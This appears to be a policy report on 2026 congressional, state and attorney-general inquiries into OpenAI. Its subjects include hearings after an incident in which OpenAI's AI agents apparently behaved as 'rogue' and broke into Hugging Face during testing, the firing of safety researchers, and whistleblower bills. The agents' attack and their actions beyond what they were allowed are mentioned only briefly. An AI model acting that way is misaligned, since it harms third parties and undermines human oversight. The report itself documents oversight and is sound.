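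Hawley accused OpenAI of redacting important details from what it had published, and called it "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour. OpenAI's own account supports Hawley on the sequence of events, as Stanciuc observed. Recklessness is harder to judge without knowing what the staff understood at the time, since a strange message board may look much more alarming after a break-in than before one. The internal communications Hawley demanded were the right evidence for judging that.

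OpenAI first answered the senators through the press. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Evans was also responding to Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, who wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models. Van Hollen's request revisited part of the five senators' 2024 question about government testing.

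Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that companies and the government should publish more about dangerous incidents and how well safeguards worked, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Blumenthal, who also took part, dismissed the companies' latest voluntary pledge to the White House as unenforceable.

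Painter was a useful witness because his organisation had seen some of OpenAI's records. But he could not explain why OpenAI's managers had restarted the tests, and Krishnan mentions no testimony from the company. The senators finished without agreeing on what to do next.

### The dismissed safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Casar said at once OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

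OpenAI rejected that description. In a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also promised to keep working with outside safety organisations.

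The researchers disputed this account. Balesni wrote that on his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. In an open letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's new model designs. They wrote that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it herself.

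Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI has ordinary privacy reasons not to discuss individual employees, and it may know something damaging that it cannot properly disclose. But Balesni had publicly invited the company to send the researchers any specific concerns in writing, so privacy alone does not explain why it gave them no details.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, took up the case. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns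 or talking to outside groups. They sent 11 groups of questions, with answers due on 13 November.

OpenAI's January policy covered reports to the authorities, but Redwood is a private research group. That left a researcher unsure how much she could safely tell Redwood, even when OpenAI had invited it to examine an incident. In 2024, employees who spoke up had risked losing their equity after they left. Now they had reason to wonder whether they could lose their jobs over ordinary conversations with outside experts.

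The lawmakers also raised a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the account is close to what employees had said about GPT-4o in 2024, and it answers the question about warnings that Casar's group had asked in August. OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned any warnings.

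Balesni, one of the researchers, worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the company's November agreements with outside evaluators included METR.

### How did 2026 differ from 2024?

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of those asking | Eight members, none writing as a committee chair | House Democrats in the minority; Blumenthal as an individual senator; Hawley as a subcommittee chair with an investigation open |
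| Documents demanded | Exit agreements, staff handbooks, messages to former employees, plans for keeping safety commitments | Agents' logs, test instructions, internal communications, records of rogue activity |
| Threat of compulsion | None behind the letters | A formal Senate investigation, but no known congressional subpoena to OpenAI; a subpoena from California |
| Response | A reply to five senators within nine days, mostly assurances; no known reply to the other two letters | A late reply to Casar, mostly references to published reports; a press statement to Hawley and no known reply to his questions |

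The clearest difference is that Hawley had opened an investigation as chair of a subcommittee, so a false written answer to him would have been much more likely to count as a crime than a false statement in the Kwon letter. A subpoena was also conceivable, though he probably could not have issued one alone.

OpenAI disclosed much more in 2026 than in 2024, but only partly because of the lawmakers. It admitted responsibility on 21 July, before they sent any of that year's letters. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had its own evidence, and outside researchers could read what the agents had left on public websites. In 2024, almost all the evidence about rushed tests and missing compute was inside OpenAI, so the company could leave questions unanswered with little risk that someone else would answer them.

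Legal compulsion came from California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena on the day of Hawley's hearing. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued in November. If his complaint that the company gave thin answers is right, the lawmakers would have needed both a subpoena and the patience to enforce it in court.

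### Where do the inquiries stand in December 2026?

All the deadlines have passed. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not replied to Blumenthal, to Hawley's sixteen questions or to the October House letter, and has not sent Casar a further answer. It may have replied privately or given documents to Hawley's staff. Congress is not publicly known to have subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident or the dismissals.

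Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised vigorous oversight of large companies, according to *Congress embraces oversight of Nvidia after years of deference to Trump* (2026). Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, and Casar, who sits on the House Oversight Committee, will be in the majority. Casar would still need the committee's chair to issue a subpoena.

Warren stands to gain the most useful position of any 2024 signatory. WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that she is on track to chair the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December that committee questioned Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for more than three hours, and voted to subpoena the commerce secretary if he did not appear two weeks later. Neither step concerned OpenAI, but the committee oversees the SEC, so Warren could ask the regulator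 what it did about the 2024 complaint. She could also ask OpenAI again for the agreements and handbooks it has never published.

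## Did any binding rule follow from the inquiries?

As of December 2026, Congress is not known to have passed any law that grew out of the 2024 inquiries. The closest candidate was the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 and which was still pending eighteen months later. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

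The binding rules placed on OpenAI in that period came from the states. California passed a law on advanced AI, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. There is no evidence that the letters from Congress caused either.

### What the whistleblower bill would do

Five of the bill's six original sponsors had taken part in the 2024 inquiries. Grassley and Schatz had written to OpenAI, and Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn had questioned witnesses at the September hearing. The sixth was Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsored a companion bill in the House, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

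Grassley's stated reason for the bill also matches his letter. The Office of Senator Grassley's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During “A Starting Point” Interview* explains that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the federal government, including Congress. He had asked OpenAI for its agreements nine months before introducing the bill.

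The bill is therefore the development most likely to have resulted from the inquiries, but the insiders deserve at least as much credit because they had made the same complaint publicly before Grassley wrote to OpenAI. In the National Whistleblower Center's *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the SEC whistleblowers, welcomed the bill and called the people behind "A Right to Warn" "the heart and soul of accountability".

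The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would stop employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing people for certain reports about AI. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. The reports can concern either of two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is any lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an AI system about as capable as the best of its time, or better.
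- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second half of that last definition matters most because it covers dangers that are not illegal. An employee also would not have to be right about the danger. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the requirement as acting in good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which is a slightly harder test because a sincere worry can still be unreasonable.

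The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect her if she tells her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Protecting internal reports would close the gap that the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision left in securities law. The bill would also protect people who testify or help with an official investigation.

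If her employer punished her anyway, she would proceed as follows:

1. She would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor.
2. If the secretary had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case.
3. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The court or the secretary could add other remedies.

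The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim. The bill's text applies that limit to the lawsuit in step 2. The complaint in step 1 follows the procedures of a federal law protecting airline workers, which sets a 90-day deadline. An employee who thought she had six years could miss that deadline and lose her claim.

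The bill's burden of proof, which comes from the same airline law, favours employees. An employee would have to show that her report contributed to her punishment. Her employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report.

This would matter in disputes like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right, but under the bill much of the burden of proof could fall on OpenAI if her objections counted as a protected report.

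No contract could take these rights away. An employer could not require staff to waive them in an exit agreement or to go through private arbitration before seeking relief.

### Would it have protected the insiders of 2024?

The hardest case is that of an employee who reported that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests for GPT-4o. Cutting a test short broke no known federal law, so she would have had to rely on the part of the bill that covers dangers.

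If an employee told a senator that testers had a week for work that needed a month, she would be describing a careless process without identifying a "specific" danger. Her position would be much stronger if she could say that early tests had shown the model giving useful help with a biological weapon and that managers had refused to allow time for a proper check. The bill might therefore fail to protect employees who complain that nobody had time to look for dangers, even if it protects those who have found one.

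Sayidali and colleagues partly answer this worry by reporting that, in cases about government employees, courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe. A court might also accept that releasing a powerful model with its most important tests unfinished was a specific danger. But the definition covers a *failure to respond* to a danger, not the danger itself, so an engineer who is the first to spot a problem and tells her manager is not yet reporting a failure by anyone. Judges would probably read the clause generously, though Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

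The other disputes of 2024 would have come out differently:

| What an employee might have reported | Closest part of the bill | Would it have protected her? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak access controls that let staff take OpenAI's best models, as Saunders described | Security vulnerability | Yes, very probably |
| Squeezed testing of GPT-4o | Failure to respond to a danger | Only if she could point to a specific danger |
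| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Failure to respond to a danger | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Missing compute for the Superalignment team | None that clearly fits | Probably not, since the danger lay years ahead |
| Contracts that required OpenAI's consent before staff spoke to the authorities | Violation of federal law | Arguable, since the violation must be connected with AI work |

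All these answers assume that she went to the government or to someone inside the company. The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public. It would not have protected the employees who told the Washington Post about GPT-4o, or the people who signed "A Right to Warn", for doing so.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows a different limit of the bill. He thought he was giving up his equity by refusing to sign an agreement, and he had not yet made a report of the kind the bill protects, so it might have done little for him when he had to decide. If he had signed, under the bill he could still have gone to Congress, and OpenAI could not lawfully have taken his equity for doing so. However, the ban on waivers preserves only the rights in the bill itself, so it would not have voided his promise never to criticise the company in public.

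### Why has the bill not passed?

The Senate referred the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025, according to the bill's official printing. Senator Grassley could not schedule a vote on his own bill because he chaired a different committee, Judiciary. That decision belonged to the health committee's chair, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a fellow Republican. Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to Cassidy in support of the bill, but Cassidy's committee is not known to have voted on it.

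Grassley then tried to bypass the committee. In June 2026, he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so an amendment to it can become law even if Congress would not make time for it as a separate bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

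The amendment's fate is unclear. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists several other amendments to the same bill as "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators had filed them but not voted on them. Most such amendments go no further. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were still negotiating the final defence bill at the start of December, when the argument over AI was mostly about selling chips to China.

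Grassley tried again to pass the bill in late September 2026, shortly before senators left to campaign for the midterm elections. The Legal 500 reports that he sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The bill did not pass, and no public account names an objector or gives a reason.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. The other may have been Grassley's, in which case the objector was a fellow Republican.

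One objection is very weak evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking one another's bills that week, on subjects from children's online safety to fraud. Some may have objected more to the shortcut than to the bills. Even so, Grassley's bill had by then been before the Senate for sixteen months, with sponsors from both parties, and the Republicans who controlled the schedule had not given it an ordinary vote.

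### Should the bill be wider or narrower?

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the bill before passing it. They praise its main features but argue that it does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI workers quiet, and that other federal whistleblower laws already contain provisions that could.

Two of those tools are relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's contracts. One is the SEC's power to act over the wording of an agreement before anyone has suffered for speaking. Under Grassley's bill, an employee would first have to be punished or threatened and then bring a case herself, which a frightened employee is unlikely to do.

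The SEC can also pay whistleblowers a share of large penalties. The Legal 500 notes that Grassley's bill offers no reward. The bill's doubling of lost pay would help an engineer on a high salary, but OpenAI's staff have often received most of their compensation as equity. A court could order the company to make up for lost equity under the bill's broader remedies, though the bill does not mention equity.

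Congress could also protect careful disclosures to outside experts. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 had been in contact with outside safety groups, which are not among the bill's protected recipients. A serious objection to adding these groups is that a company cannot easily protect its secrets if employees may choose which outsiders to trust. Congress could limit the protection to groups that a regulator has approved.

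There is also a case for narrowing the bill. Its definition of an employer covers almost any business that pays someone to work, and its five alternative descriptions of artificial intelligence cover far more than chatbots. It excludes common products with built-in AI, such as word processors, but a hospital or bank that used a specialised AI tool could still fall under it. Those employers are already subject to other whistleblower laws and might reasonably ask why they need another.

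Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, made a similar argument when he blocked Kennedy's bill. He said that AI would be used throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The argument has less force against Grassley's bill, because employers can obey an anti-retaliation law by not retaliating against staff, while a kill switch requirement would make every covered company install one.

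A better objection is that the bill does not define an "appropriate" response to a danger. Experts disagree on how to measure the risks of advanced AI, as Toner told the Senate, so a company could not always know in advance whether its response was good enough. That uncertainty would do little harm, because the bill only bars the company from punishing the person who reported a poor response and does not punish the response itself.

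### How close are the other bills in Congress?

Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework covers more of what the lawmakers asked OpenAI than any other federal proposal, but it cannot be a result of the inquiries because the two senators published it in September 2023, ten months before the first letter. Under the framework, companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent oversight body. To get one, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents, and the body could audit them. Two witnesses praised the framework at the 2024 hearing, but it did not become law.

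The pair later introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. In September 2026, they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month, Hawley's safety bill was one of three AI bills with no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for passing anything before the midterms as "essentially shut".

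Lori Trahan, who wrote to OpenAI with Warren in 2024, has the strongest personal connection of anyone working on broader legislation. In June 2026, she and Obernolte published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe its main duties for the largest developers:

- They would publish their safety frameworks.
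- Outside auditors would examine them twice a year.
- They would report critical incidents to federal regulators.
- A company that did not comply could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The audits are close to what Toner had recommended to the Senate. But for three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and safety advocates and labour groups objected. A federal rule that replaced a stronger state rule could leave a company like OpenAI with fewer obligations than before.

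Trahan and Obernolte also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). By late November Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Her 2024 letter did not mention that last subject, which suggests that she was responding to newer worries as well as old ones.

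The same is true of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Mark Warner and Brian Schatz introduced in 2026 with Andy Kim of New Jersey. Warner and Schatz had both signed the first letter to OpenAI. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes the bill as one of the responses to voters' anxiety and to AI executives' warnings about rogue agents. The events of that summer explain its timing better than the senators' earlier dealings with OpenAI, though those dealings may have shaped their views.

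The talks on AI legislation between Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have the weakest link to the inquiries. Klobuchar had attended the 2024 hearing and cosponsored Grassley's bill, but Thune and Cruz had signed none of the letters. The talks have not produced a law.

The midterm elections improved the prospects for some of these bills, but none is likely to pass soon. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. In September 2026, he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and he has preferred voluntary commitments by the companies. Democrats can investigate without his consent, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that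 the new majorities will also control the power to subpoena.

### What California required

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

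In 2024, OpenAI was free to ignore the five senators' request for documents showing how it would meet its commitments to the White House. Under SB 53, it must publish its plan, and it can be penalised for misleading the public about whether it is following that plan. But each company still writes its own framework, and the law does not set a minimum number of days for testing a model, so a company could comply with a framework that promises little.

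SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. It bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop them from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. The largest companies must provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports at least quarterly. Warren and Trahan had asked OpenAI how many complaints reached its board, and this rule would at least ensure that directors heard about them.

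The protection is narrow in two ways. First, the danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues prefer Grassley's standard for this reason. Second, the final law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department could see the same problem and have no protection. Critics complained that late amendments had reduced the number of people the law protects.

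For rushed testing, however, SB 53 may be more useful than Grassley's bill, because it also protects covered employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. If OpenAI's published framework promised a test and managers skipped it to meet a launch date, a safety researcher could report that without having to show that the model posed a catastrophic danger.

The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model undermining human control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, but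 conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that drafts its own rules has an advantage in such a dispute, but critics could now point to a published text and ask an official to enforce it.

The letters from Congress had little influence on SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had introduced an earlier AI safety bill in February 2024, before the resignations at OpenAI and five months before the first letter. Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their work for the new one. The OpenAI insiders may have strengthened the case for protecting whistleblowers, but they did so by going public, so California's legislators could hear them without Congress's help.

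### What the attorneys general could demand

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI than the lawmakers did, because the company needed their agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit parent was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In both states, the attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's assets, so an objection from either could have delayed or stopped the plan.

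Part of a large investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. When the five senators wrote in 2024, OpenAI could send a partial answer and carry on with its business, but doing the same with the attorneys general could have delayed the restructuring and put billions of dollars at risk.

The company gave ground twice. In May 2025, it abandoned a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and said that it had decided this after discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In October, Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to a revised plan, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main conditions on safety were these:

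- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business.
- When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, including stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe meetings of the business's board but may not be a member of it.
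- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Several of these conditions resemble what lawmakers asked about in 2024, such as who could veto a release. OpenAI's safety committee could already delay a model, but the company's board could have withdrawn that power at any time. After October 2025, the power was backed by a commitment OpenAI had made to officials who could take it to court. OpenAI wrote that it had made several changes because of its discussions with those officials. It is not known to have written anything similar about Congress.

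The attorneys general's conditions did not require OpenAI to account for the compute it had pledged to alignment research or to publish its exit agreements, though the letters had raised both issues. These issues were further from the attorneys general's legal responsibility to protect a charity's mission and assets.

Critics doubted that the conditions would restrain the company. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control illusory because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's and the company's boards also had mostly the same members, so the nonprofit's directors would largely be supervising themselves. OpenAI said the nonprofit remained in control and that the restructuring gave it far more money to pursue its mission.

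The events of 2026 have not settled that disagreement. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. A company under effective supervision might well take these steps, but so might one worried about lawsuits and its reputation. OpenAI has not publicly said whether the committee ordered either one.

Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Florida has asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). OpenAI can contest these demands in court but cannot lawfully ignore them, as it could the 2024 letters.
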